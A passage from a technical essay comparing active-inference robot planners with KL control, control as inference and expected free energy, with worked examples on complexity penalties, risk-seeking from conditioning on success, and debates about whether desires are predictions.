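Todorov interprets the divergence as an expected penalty. The penalty for each possible next state is the logarithm of how much more probable the controller has made that state. This approach is now usually called KL control. Developers of language models use a similar penalty to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour while they train it towards a new aim.

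*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a coin that costs 1 when it lands heads and nothing when it lands tails. The coin is fair by default, but the agent can bias it. Leaving it fair has an expected cost of 0.5. Making it always land tails removes that cost but adds a KL cost of 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the agent gives heads a probability of 0.27.

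When there are many steps, the best probabilities have the form of the tilted prior:

chosen probability of next state = passive probability × exp(−v(next state)) / constant

where v is the lowest total cost the agent can expect from a state onwards, including what it will pay for control later. The factor exp(−v) takes the place of the goal likelihood, with a weight of 1. For any state s before the end, substituting this solution back into the cost gives

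exp(−v(s)) = exp(−cost of s) × Σ passive probability of s′ × exp(−v(s′)), summed over next states s′

This equation is linear in exp(−v), so a computer can solve it for all states at once without trying out actions. Ordinary control problems are hard because they require minimising over actions at every state.

The solution requires the agent to give zero probability to any transition whose passive probability is zero. Todorov sees this as an advantage because it rules out physically impossible moves, such as jumping straight to the goal. For possible transitions, the control cost of one step cannot exceed −ln of the smallest passive probability available. The other costs can therefore outweigh it if they are made large enough, which amounts to lowering β. Todorov did this on a map of 190,914 internet routers, with a random walk as the passive dynamics and a cost of 40 for every step before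 the destination. Rounding the results down gave the exact length of the shortest path from every router. A default that contained no information about the destination did no harm here, because it allowed every step the agent needed.

The penalty can also differ between goals at the same distance. In a small network, Todorov compares a state from which either of two paths leads to the goal equally quickly with a state from which only one does. The agent can follow the passive dynamics without penalty in the first state, but in the second it incurs a penalty of 0.6 for avoiding the wrong turn. Similarly, the robots should need to depart less from habit to reach a goal that many habitual routes lead to than one that only a single unusual route leads to.

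Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, use Todorov's mathematics to model decisions in the brain. They replace the passive dynamics with a "default policy", a set of soft assumptions about which choices the agent will make later. In their example with two options and no default preference, the agent chooses the better one with probability 0.73. They describe the default's effect as a soft bias that disappears in an appropriate limit, and treat the penalty for overriding the default as a possible source of mental effort.

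They tested the approximation on decision trees with seven levels and random costs between 0 and 10 at each state. With a uniform default policy, the model's average cost over 100 simulations was close to the best possible. The model also computes a map of how closely the default policy links the states to one another. Because this map depends on the default policy but not on the goal, the model can compute it once and reuse it when the rewards change.

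Reward has shaped the robots' prior but not these defaults. Todorov's random walk has no merit of its own, and Piray and Daw used the same uniform default for almost all their simulations. KL control provides a way to penalise departures from any default, but no reason to think that staying near the default is good. So if habit is a good guide in the maze, that is because of the reward training.

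Bounded rationality can also justify penalising divergence from a default. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* defines a bounded-rational policy as one that does as well as possible under a limit on the resources for computing it, such as time and energy. If we measure those resources by the divergence from a default, the best policy under a fixed limit is again the tilted prior, and β is the amount by which one more unit of divergence would reduce the goal error. In the Gaussian example, a limit of 0.60 corresponds to β = 4. This justification suits a brain or machine that uses up resources when it departs from routine. It fits the 2024 robot less well, because the robot may evaluate up to 4,096 candidate settings for one movement and still end up exactly where it would have by habit.

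KL control also shows more precisely how counting on luck can mislead a planner. Piray and Daw describe a task that their model fails. One option leads to a state where the agent gains 10 or loses 10 with equal probability, whatever it does next. The other leads to a state with a higher expected value, but the model picks the first. It first solves the task as though the agent could control every transition, which would let the agent turn a fair gamble into a sure win for a control cost of 0.69. With a weight of 1 on that cost, the model therefore values the gamble at about 9.3, although its expected value is 0.

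The robots could make a similar mistake with the door that sometimes opens by itself. If it opens once in a hundred runs and the prior reflects this, a plan that requires it to open by itself has a complexity penalty of 4.6 times β, which is only 0.46 at the 2024 setting.

### How the term improves habit in training

In training, the policy network learns from intentions that the program infers in hindsight from a present view and a later one. An agent without a goal must draw its intentions from the prior instead. Han and colleagues derive a bound to explain why this habitual behaviour still improves.

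Let a* be the best movement in the present situation, P(a* | z) the probability that the policy produces it from intention z, and h the network's memory of what the robot has seen. The loss of habitual behaviour is then minus the logarithm of the probability that an intention from the prior leads to a*:

L = −ln ∫ P(a* | z) p(z | h) dz

Multiplying and dividing by the hindsight distribution q(z) changes nothing, but turns the integral into an average under q:

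L = −ln ∫ q(z) [P(a* | z) p(z | h) / q(z)] dz

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. The minus sign reverses the inequality:

L ≤ −∫ q(z) ln [P(a* | z) p(z | h) / q(z)] dz

Splitting the logarithm into two parts gives the result:

L ≤ −E(ln P(a* | z)) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | h))

The first part is the policy's loss when it acts on hindsight intentions, and the second is the complexity term. If the policy does well with those intentions and the prior is close to them, acting from habit must work fairly well too.

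As an invented example, suppose the best movement has a probability of 0.95 when the intention is "left" and 0.05 when it is "right". The probability of "left" is 0.95 in hindsight and 0.9 by habit. The bound is then 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22, and the actual habitual loss is −ln 0.86 = 0.15.

The inequality is sound, but it describes the robots' training only loosely. It weights the two parts equally, whereas Han and colleagues multiplied the complexity term by 0.1 and the policy loss by 100,000, so the program minimised a different sum. Because the terms have different units, the millionfold ratio between the weights doesn't measure the relative influence of the two losses. The derivation also assumes that the learned estimate of future reward identifies the best movement, but early in training that estimate will often be wrong.

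The 2024 program can lower the divergence by changing the prior as well as the hindsight distribution. If the hindsight intentions have variance σ² and their mean lies a distance d from the prior's mean, the divergence is smallest when the prior's variance is σ² + d². For example, if σ² is 0.2 and d is 1, the prior's variance should be 1.2. The habitual prior therefore widens when hindsight intentions keep falling away from its mean, as they may after the rewards change. This happens only in training, because the prior's network stays fixed while the robot plans.

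A learned prior also changes the effect of heavily weighting the complexity term. Matsumoto and Tani note that in models with a fixed Gaussian prior, more weight pulls the intentions towards that prior and discourages the network from memorising its examples. In their own network, the prior depends on earlier steps and can learn to match the examples, so a heavy weight in training makes behaviour more deterministic and memorisation more likely. It is therefore accurate to say that more weight makes behaviour more habitual when planning with frozen networks, but too simple for training.

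### Bad actions and bad habits

In 2023, Han and colleagues also wrote that the complexity term should stop the robot from doing inappropriate things, such as hitting the wall, by keeping the inferred intention near the prior. The Jensen bound does not support this, because it shows that good goal-directed behaviour implies good habits, not the reverse.

A related guarantee holds, but it is weaker than the claim. In a given situation, the same policy network turns both kinds of intention into movements, so the divergence between the two distributions of movements cannot exceed the divergence between the intentions. This limits how far the robot's behaviour can change in one step, but it only loosely limits the probability of any particular event. If the robot hits the wall once in 1,000 steps when acting from habit, a divergence of 1.68, as in the Gaussian example with β = 1, still allows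 the probability of hitting it to rise to about one in three.

The planner would go that far only if doing so made the predicted view match the goal better, but then nothing else in the free energy would prevent it. Han and colleagues left reward out of the planning sum because they assumed that habitual behaviour can already achieve the goal. The 10-point penalty for hitting a wall therefore affects the robot's plans only through what the networks learned from it.

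Small departures can also add up. The 2024 planner counts only the current step's divergence and starts again from zero at the next step. A divergence of 0.1 per step comes to 6 over 60 steps, enough to make the robot certain to follow a route it would take by habit once in about 400 runs. By contrast, Todorov's agent considers the control costs of all later steps when choosing the next one, and GLean adds up the divergences over its whole plan.

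The size of a change in intention also doesn't reliably predict its consequences. Near the point where the policy switches from left to right, a slight shift can send the robot to the other exit, while elsewhere a large shift may hardly alter the movement. This sensitivity is useful in the maze because the robot can change exits while adding little to the complexity term. If such a point separated a safe movement from a dangerous one, the term would also do little to discourage a switch to the dangerous movement.

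The complexity term reliably preserves habit, good or bad. If a robot has learned to cut a corner so closely that it sometimes scrapes the wall, a plan that takes the corner wider has higher complexity. If an exit stops giving a reward, the prior keeps favouring that exit until further training changes the prior. Han and colleagues suggest that the divergence may be one reason the goal-directed part of their robot was also slow to adapt to new rewards after long training.

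The robots' collision-free routes through the maze don't show how much the complexity term contributes to safety, because the policy network had already learned from reward to avoid walls. Measuring the term's contribution would require planning with the same trained networks while giving the term several different weights, including zero, and counting the collisions.

### Goals outside habit

A goal outside the agent's habits is hard to reach for two reasons. First, the intentions that would reach it are improbable under the prior, so the complexity term penalises them and the plan stops short, as in the Gaussian example at β = 4. Lowering the term's weight fixes this. Second, the policy has not learned the necessary movements, and the world model may not predict their results correctly. Lowering the weight makes this second problem worse, because the search then enters regions where the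 predictions are unreliable. When Matsumoto and Tani set goals in an area between two familiar areas, their planner turned off along a familiar branch, which they attributed to the prior.

Han and colleagues accept that habits have to be varied enough to contain the actions a goal needs. A skilled painter can draw a rabbit with a mouse's ears at the first attempt, but nobody paints something like the Mona Lisa without long practice. They consider goals outside habit relatively rare.

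How often a goal falls outside an agent's habits depends on its training. The robots learned to use both exits because both gave the same reward. With a larger reward on the left, a well-trained robot would have settled on the left exit, and the view from the right exit would have become an unusual goal. Reward training that finds the single best way to do something leaves the agent fewer habits to plan with. An agent with one narrow task should therefore meet goals outside its habits quite often.

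Han and colleagues propose two remedies for such cases, further learning and a search over raw actions, but both have drawbacks. Further learning can extend the prior, the policy and the world model together, but the agent needs experience near the goal, and its habits don't lead there. The 2024 robot got its first experience from 100,000 steps of random movement, which is feasible in a small maze but much less so for a machine that can break things.

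A search over raw actions would bypass both the prior and the policy. But the robots' world models predict views from intentions, so planning with movements would need a second model that predicts what each movement does, like the one in Tani's 1996 robot. Such a search could also produce the false plans that Matsumoto and Tani introduced the prior to avoid. It would work best in places that the agent has explored but no longer visits by habit, where the model's predictions are still good and the prior is the only obstacle.

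## How this differs from maximising reward

Reward trains the robots' habits but isn't used directly in their planning. In the 2023 maze, the robot learned to increase its expected return, the average total of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.9, so the 100 points for leaving were worth about 35 from ten steps away and 21 from fifteen. The robot doesn't use these points when it plans towards a picture.

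Model-based reinforcement learning agents also have a world model. Han and colleagues point out that these agents use its predictions either to practise on imagined experience or to search for the plan with the highest return. The robots' search looks much the same, but it scores each plan by how probable the plan makes one particular observation.

### Practising on goals

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is closer to active inference, since it also produces an agent that goes where someone asks. Its network receives a goal throughout training and learns which movements bring a high return for each combination of situation and goal. After training, the network turns a camera image and a goal into a movement in one quick pass.

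| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning | Planning by free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer specifies | a number for each outcome | a goal, and a number for reaching it | a goal observation |
| What the agent optimises | expected return | expected return for the current goal | log-likelihood of the goal, less the weighted complexity term |
| When the goal enters | only through the reward | in training and afterwards | at planning |
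| What the agent computes for each decision | one pass through the policy network | one pass, with the goal as an input | a search over intentions, then one pass |

The columns describe the usual model-free versions of reinforcement learning. A goal-conditioned agent does its computing in advance, while the robots wait until someone sets a goal and then repeat the computation at every step. This is wasteful for an agent with a few fixed destinations, but makes more sense for one whose goals nobody can list beforehand.

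For a recurring goal, Han and colleagues trained an extra network on the 2023 robot's own goal-directed runs to produce the right intention directly. The robot then pursued that goal quickly, without a search.

Reward can also affect the choice of goal. In the 2024 habit-formation experiments, Han and colleagues start from the principle that goals should depend on value, so the program, rather than a person, supplies the goal image. It picks one at random from the robot's memories of the best-rewarded positions. The planner still receives only the image.

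### A reward as a log-probability

The two approaches look further apart on paper than they are, because one can write a reward as the logarithm of a probability. The resulting theory is called control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable to every time step, meaning "this step was optimal", and defines its probability as

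p(optimal | state, action) = exp(reward)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them achieves this. The agent then supposes that every step was optimal and infers what it must have done. Over a whole trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, the exponentials multiply:

p(trajectory | every step optimal) = p(trajectory) × exp(total reward) / constant

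This distribution over trajectories has the same form as the tilted prior in KL control. If actions fully determine what happens and the agent has no habits, the trajectory with the highest total reward is the most probable. Each unit of reward lost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less probable.

To obtain a policy, Levine looks for the one whose trajectories have the smallest KL divergence from this distribution. In a world without chance, that policy maximises

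E(Σ [r(s_t, a_t) + H(π(· | s_t))]), summed over all steps

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward and π the policy. H is the entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. It is 0 for a certain choice and 0.69 for a fair coin toss. Soft actor-critic, which trains the robots' policy network, maximises this objective with an adjustable weight on the entropy, called the temperature. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, list the benefits of the entropy term as better exploration, more stable training and a way to learn from stored experience.

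As an invented example, take a single choice between rewards of −1 and −2. Always taking the better option scores −1. Tossing a coin scores −1.5 + 0.69 = −0.81. The best score is −0.69, for choosing the better option 73% of the time. In general, if Q is the value of an action, counting the reward and entropy still to come, the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions

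Here V is −0.69, the best score found above. At a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1, the agent would choose the worse option only about once in 22,000 decisions. As the temperature approaches zero, the objective becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

The entropy term is a complexity term in disguise. For a choice among n options,

H(π) = ln n − KL(π ‖ uniform)

so paying an agent for entropy amounts to charging it for departing from a habit of choosing uniformly. If a learned habit replaces the uniform one, the agent maximises expected reward minus the divergence from habit. Reversing the sign turns this into the planners' free energy, with reward where the log-likelihood of the goal was and the temperature in the place of β. The translation also works backwards: one could pay an agent ln p(goal image | z) for choosing intention z, and for that one decision it would have the planner's objective.

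So far, the two approaches differ mostly in notation and timing. The translation between them applies most directly when the agent already knows how the world works. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) defines reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system, and offers a modified scheme, K-learning, to treat the statistical side of that problem in a principled way.

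### Value in the prior or in the likelihood

Much of the active-inference literature instead represents value as a prior over observations. Preferred observations are given high probability, so the agent expects to get what it prefers. In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, the incentive value of an outcome is its log prior probability. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* converts returns into such a prior with a softmax function, which exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1. Returns of 0, 1 and 2 would become prior probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

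Control as inference leaves the model of the world unbiased and encodes value in the likelihood of the added optimality variable. Millidge and colleagues regard this as the main difference between the two frameworks. Active inference puts preferences in the prior, which gives expected free energy a term for gaining information, whereas control as inference explores only through the randomness that its entropy term encourages. They also construct a version of active inference with value in the likelihood. If the likelihood is chosen suitably and the agent observes the full state of the world, this version has exactly the same objective as control as inference.

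By this test, the OIST robots are closer to control as inference than the method's name suggests. Their prior over intentions encodes habit but no preference for the goal. The goal image is treated as an observation with a likelihood, just as "this step was optimal" is in control as inference. The sum has no term that favours gaining information for its own sake, so a robot that didn't know which of two rooms contained the desired view would have no special reason to go and look. The published proofs that active inference can be reward-optimal concern expected free energy, so they don't cover these planners.

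### The problem of luck

Even when written in the same notation, inferring an action by assuming the goal is reached and choosing the action most likely to reach it can give different results. In another invented example, an agent takes actions A and B equally often by habit. A reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5. A reward-maximising agent that earns one point for reaching the goal always chooses B and succeeds half the time.

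Conditioning on success gives B the probability

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 5/6

An agent that draws its action from this posterior succeeds with probability 1/6 × 0.1 + 5/6 × 0.5, or about 43%. The posterior correctly gives the share of successes that come from B, but the agent shouldn't choose B at that rate, because every choice of A lowers its chance of success.

A small complexity weight seems to solve this if the model has already averaged over everything the agent cannot control. The odds of B over A are then 5 to the power 1/β, which is almost ten million to one at the 2024 setting of 0.1. But the robots' intention may include some of the things the agent cannot control, as in the earlier case of a door that sometimes opens by itself. If z contains both the action and the chance outcome, the planner has to consider four possibilities.

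| Intention | Probability under habit | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A, with luck | 0.05 | 1 |
| A, without luck | 0.45 | 0 |
| B, with luck | 0.25 | 1 |
| B, without luck | 0.25 | 0 |

Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power changes nothing, so the best distribution now gives B a probability of 5/6 at every positive β. If β is zero, unlikely chance events carry no penalty. "A, with luck" and "B, with luck" then explain the goal equally well, and an agent that picks between them at random succeeds only 30% of the time.

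A planner that settles on one intention would still prefer B at any positive weight, because B depends less on luck. B's margin is β ln 5, or 0.16 at the 2024 setting. The accuracy term sums errors over thousands of colour values, so a slightly better predicted picture for A could reverse the choice.

When outcomes differ in reward, conditioning on success makes an agent seek risk. Levine shows that exact inference values an action at

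Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E(exp(V(next state)))

Suppose one action leads to a state worth −1, and another leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth −10. The gamble is worth −5 on average, but this formula values it at −0.69, which ranks it above the certain −1. Assuming that everything went well makes it more likely that the agent won, so the inference changes the odds of the gamble as well as the choice of action. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent has some control over the world's dynamics and incurs a penalty for using it. Piray and Daw's model overvalued its gamble for the same reason.

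### Keeping chance out of the plan

Levine's remedy keeps the dynamics fixed, so the inference can change the probabilities of actions but not the model's probabilities of what follows each action. The last term of the formula then becomes E(V(next state)), the ordinary average, and the gamble is worth −5 again. Soft actor-critic is based on this corrected theory, so the robots' habits come from an algorithm with a safeguard against counting on luck that their planners lack.

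Freezing the dynamics also helps in the example with A and B, provided failure has a finite penalty. If failure had a goal likelihood of exactly zero, any action that might fail would score minus infinity. If failure has a log-likelihood of −10 and success 0, A scores −9 on average and B scores −5, so the agent chooses B about 98% of the time and succeeds about 49% of the time. Applying this to the robots would be harder. The program would have to hold the part of the intention z that represents chance at its prior and search only over the rest, but the networks learn z without labels for which part is which.

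The same fault affects systems trained by supervised learning to predict the action that went with a given outcome, such as Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the situation and a desired return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a small gambling task. One action always gives a reward of 1, while another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Of the recorded runs with a reward of exactly 1, a third came from the gamble. A system that imitates those runs therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

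Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such a system can reach a goal consistently only if, given the actions so far, knowing that a run reached the goal gives no further information about the outcomes of chance events. They note that final states, like returns, often fail this condition, so the result also applies to goal pictures.

Their remedy, ESPER, first sorts recorded runs into clusters. Training makes the cluster labels help predict the agent's actions without helping predict how the world responds. It then computes each cluster's average return and trains the policy on those averages. In the example above, A and B would form clusters with averages of 0.1 and 0.5, so an agent asked for 0.5 would choose B.

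Paster and colleagues tested this on three tasks where the best possible average score is 1. On the gambling task, ESPER scored 1.0 and conditioning on the raw return scored −0.02. The scores were 0.99 and 0.80 on the board game Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 0.81 and 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048. These are averages over only three training runs, but the gaps are wide. CQL, an established method that estimates values from recorded data, matched ESPER on the gambling task and scored lower on the other two.

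Hidden causes produce a related error. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from the expert's choices. An agent without that knowledge then uses the model to act. It picks box 1 at random, treats its choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

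Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the agent's own actions as interventions. An intervention can be evidence about its effects but not about its causes, so the belief about the prize stays at one half. They argue that goal-conditioned planning fails in general because choosing a goal is also something the agent does, and conditioning on it gives false information about hidden facts. Their correction requires a model of what causes what, and it doesn't settle the choice between A and B, which involves no hidden cause. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 were already right, and the agent still has to choose the larger one.

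### Whether the mazes could have exposed it

Paster and colleagues observe that most standard benchmarks for learning from recorded data are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the fault. The mazes have the same limitation. In the 2023 goal trials, the robot always started from the same place and the experimenters switched off the random noise in its movements. With almost no randomness left, any workable plan succeeded, so the reported success rates of 97% or more are little guide to how the planner would handle uncertain outcomes.

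The 2021 maze did contain a hidden chance event, the choice of corner for the reward. But the reward was invisible, so a corner looked the same whether or not the reward was there, and a picture of the corner was a safe goal. If the goal had been to receive the reward, the planner could have inferred that the reward was in whichever corner the robot was heading for, much as Ortega's agent does with its box.

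A fair test would need two gated routes to the same view. One gate would open in a tenth of the trials and the other in half, and the robot would have to commit to a route before seeing either gate. If its habits favoured neither route, success rates near 50%, 43% and 30% would distinguish the three ways of choosing.

Reward training might hide the fault even there, because a robot that earned points behind the gates would soon habitually use the better one. If the robot already chose B nine times in ten out of habit, conditioning on success would raise that to 98% and the success rate to 49%. The robots are most vulnerable to the fault when a new goal depends on luck in a way that past rewards did not.

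### Whether a desire is a prediction

Active inference treats desires as predictions, and some critics think this invites wishful thinking, where an agent infers a lucky outcome because it wants it. On a strong version of the theory, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it will press and that it will not be hungry afterwards. The explanation doesn't involve a separate desire for food.

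Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. A belief should change when it fails to match the world, whereas a desire is a reason to change the world. If a single prediction can serve as either, its precision determines which. A very precise prediction changes little in response to evidence and drives action until it comes true. But more weight on the prediction means less weight on the senses, so a prediction that is serving as a desire can't also be a belief that responds to evidence.

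Their example is a hand that is about to pick up a mug. One state cannot represent both that the hand is at the person's side and that it should be on the mug. According to the theory, the brain resolves this by turning down its perception of the movement until the prediction has come true. Yon and colleagues reply that people do perceive their movements as they make them, and correct a reach when something disturbs it halfway. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same concern.

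People with an addiction can feel compelled to take a drug that they don't expect to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe have no effect. Both cases are easier to describe if beliefs and desires are two kinds of mental state rather than one.

The philosopher Colin Klein raised a different difficulty, which *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) discusses as the "Humean challenge". A starving creature that predicts it will eat could remove the prediction error by finding food or by dropping the prediction. If reducing error is its only aim, the theory has to explain why it doesn't drop the prediction, which is easier.

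Defenders answer that some predictions cannot be revised in this way. In *Beyond desire?* (2020), Andy Clark treats desires as webs of prior beliefs, some of which are positioned to cause action. Those that keep a creature alive are deeply ingrained and very precise, and shifts in precision account for the others. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022), Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer accept that the mathematics has no term called "desire". They deny that this conflicts with ordinary explanations by belief and desire, because their models include preferred observations, which function as desires.

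Kiverstein and colleagues think that both replies leave out feeling. A body temperature outside roughly 36.5 to 37.5 °C produces an error that the body registers as discomfort, and they argue that such feelings help to set the precision of predictions. They extend the idea from bodily needs to habits and skills, so a missed cup also counts as an error for a regular coffee drinker. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, also treats feeling as central and argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. On this account, a desire is an inference that runs from the agent's general emotional state down to its confidence in particular plans, and being able to delay action gives the agent time to make this inference.

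These replies explain reasonably well why a hungry animal doesn't simply revise its expectations. They treat some predictions as preferred and protect them from evidence, which gives those predictions the main feature that Yon and colleagues require of a desire. The mathematics still holds, but the claim that the mind contains only one kind of state looks much weaker. Yon and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, in which an agent has separate predictions about the world and about its own possible actions. They would welcome this compromise, but say it gives up part of the promised unification.

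The robots' planning doesn't depend on the strong claim. The goal picture stays fixed until the experimenter or the program changes it, so the planner can't lower free energy by giving up the goal, and Klein's difficulty doesn't arise. Because the current camera image has its own term in the sum, the robot can also register that it is at the foot of the maze while planning to be at the exit.

The two directions of fit still mix only in the intention, because the search adjusts all of z towards the goal, including any part that describes what the world will do. Levine's frozen dynamics would restore the separation that Yon and colleagues ask for, because the goal could then change what the agent does but not its forecast of whether the door will open.

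## Expected free energy and habits in discrete models

The maze and robot planners lower the free energy of one observation, the goal. Most of Friston's work on planning instead scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, in models small enough to write out as tables. These models list the possible hidden states (such as where the agent and the food are), observations and actions, along with the probabilities that connect them. The agent computes G for every plan and favours plans with low G, in proportion to exp(−G). This literature calls a plan a "policy", although it is usually a fixed sequence of actions.

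The goal is a distribution p*(x) over observations that gives preferred observations a high probability. The agent can't know what it will observe, so G is an average over the observations it predicts, which is why G is called the expected free energy.

### Two ways to split the score

For a single step of a plan,

G = KL(q(x) ‖ p*(x)) + E(H(p(x | s)))

where q(x) is the predicted distribution of observations under the plan, p(x | s) the probability of an observation in hidden state s, and H the entropy. The first term is called risk, and measures how far the predicted observations depart from the preferred ones. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Adding and subtracting the entropy of q(x) gives the other split:

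G = −E(ln p*(x)) − [H(q(x)) − E(H(p(x | s)))]

Now the first term is the goal value with its sign reversed, and the bracket is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the two versions are equal for whole plans too. If the agent is also unsure of the model's probabilities, a further term, novelty, rewards observations that help it learn those probabilities.

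*Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) simulates a rat that starts at the centre of a maze with three arms. Food is in the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm reveals which. The rat has two moves and can't leave the left or right arm once inside. The correct arm gives a reward with probability 0.98, the other with probability 0.02. A reward has a utility of 3, finding no reward in the left or right arm has a utility of −3, and everything else has a utility of 0. Exponentiating these utilities and scaling the results to add up to 1 over the maze's seven possible observations gives p*(x). The scores for one move are as follows.

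| Move | Average of ln p*(x) | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | −3.77 | 0 | 3.77 | 0 | 3.77 |
| Enter the left arm without knowing where the food is | −3.77 | 0.60 | 3.07 | 0.10 | 3.17 |
| Visit the cue | −3.77 | 0.69 | 3.07 | 0 | 3.07 |
| Enter the left arm after the cue has indicated left | −0.89 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The first three moves have the same goal value, because finding food and missing it are equally likely and their utilities cancel. The moves differ only in information gain, which is slightly higher for the cue because it is always accurate. A difference of 0.10 makes the cue only 1.1 times as probable as the left arm, so Friston and colleagues also multiply G by a precision to make the better move more probable.

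A reward maximiser could reach the same decision without a term for information. Going to the cue and then to the indicated arm has an average total utility of 0 + 2.88, whereas entering an arm blindly and staying there averages 0. But the first total is correct only if the second move depends on what the cue shows. An agent that scores fixed sequences of actions can't account for that dependence, and the information gain partly compensates for this limitation.

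### The robots' objective has no such term

The robots' planners search only for whatever would explain the goal. If the goal were the sight of food, a planner could explain it by assuming that the food is on the left and the robot goes left, and a detour to the cue would not improve the fit. So the 2021 objective of Han, Tani and Doya contains neither the average over possible observations nor the information gain, although they once called it "expected free energy".

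Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, tested a planner that works much like this, but with preferred states instead of a goal image. In a T-maze similar to the rat's, it never visited the cue in 200 episodes and found the reward in 48% of them. Planners using expected free energy visited the cue and found the reward in every episode.

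### Where expected free energy comes from

The usual argument for expected free energy is that an agent which exists by minimising free energy must expect itself to choose plans that will minimise it in future. Future observations are unknown, so the agent minimises the expected value instead. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the premise but argue that it leads to a different formula. They call this the free energy of the future, and set it beside expected free energy:

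free energy of the future = E(ln q(s | x) − ln p*(x, s))

expected free energy = E(ln q(s) − ln p*(x, s))

Here p*(x, s) is the agent's model after biasing it towards preferred observations. The formulas differ only in their first term, which is the belief about the state after the observation in one and before it in the other. The average gap between those two beliefs is the information gain, so

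expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

On this analysis, the value of information doesn't follow from minimising free energy but is subtracted as an extra term. Millidge and colleagues add that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on −E(ln p*(x)), just as ordinary free energy bounds the improbability of an observation from above. Expected free energy normally lies below −E(ln p*(x)), as it does for the cue in the table (3.07 against 3.77), so reducing it further doesn't tighten any bound.

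They also say that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration, because one can write it with the information gain as a penalty. That depends on how the preferences enter the model. If p*(x, s) is p*(x) q(s | x), as in their own definition of expected free energy, the two terms in q(s | x) cancel and only −E(ln p*(x)) remains. The agent then ignores information but doesn't avoid it, and gives the first three moves in the table the same score of 3.77. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) finds the same cancellation. Once Kouw turns the score into a proper variational free energy and holds the model's predictions fixed, only the goal value and a divergence between the chosen plans and their prior remain.

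The robots' objective is closely related to the free energy of the future. If we replace the predicted observations with the goal, and the biased model with the ordinary one, we get the robots' objective with a complexity weight of 1.

Millidge and colleagues propose replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence of the agent's predictions from its preferences, taken over states and observations together. It has the same information term as expected free energy but, unlike expected free energy, becomes ordinary free energy once the observation is known. If the agent's inferences are accurate, however, it equals the risk alone. In the maze, the cue and an unknown arm would therefore both score 3.07.

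Friston's group defends the original formula on other grounds. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces its form to a version of the free energy principle about systems' paths through time. Friston and colleagues' 2022 introduction to the principle uses the formula to specify the most likely path of an autonomous system. Millidge and colleagues had already objected to an earlier argument from physics because, in their view, it still leaves unexplained why agents should minimise the physical quantity it starts from.

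### Adding the information term as a prior

Since 2025, a group in Eindhoven has tried to settle the matter by changing the model and keeping ordinary variational free energy. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, multiply the model by a preference for certain future states and by three "epistemic priors":

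prior on plans ∝ exp(H(q(s | plan)))

prior on states ∝ exp(−H(q(x | s)))

prior on states and observations ∝ exp(KL(q(θ | x, s) ‖ q(θ | s)))

where θ stands for the model's unknown parameters. The first favours plans that keep future states open, the second states that produce clear observations, and the third observations from which the agent can learn. Taking logarithms removes the exponentials, and the free energy of the enlarged model becomes

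F = E(G(plan)) + KL(q ‖ p)

with p the original model. Minimising F therefore lowers expected free energy together with a complexity term.

The algebra works, but it doesn't answer Millidge and colleagues. De Vries and colleagues choose the priors to produce G, and an agent could minimise variational free energy just as consistently without them. The priors are also odd because they depend on q, the beliefs that the agent is still working out. The theorem does offer a single objective for perception and planning, which standard inference methods can minimise step by step, with a usable answer at any time. It doesn't provide a procedure for doing so. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) supplied the first, in which parts of the model repeatedly exchange probabilities until they agree.

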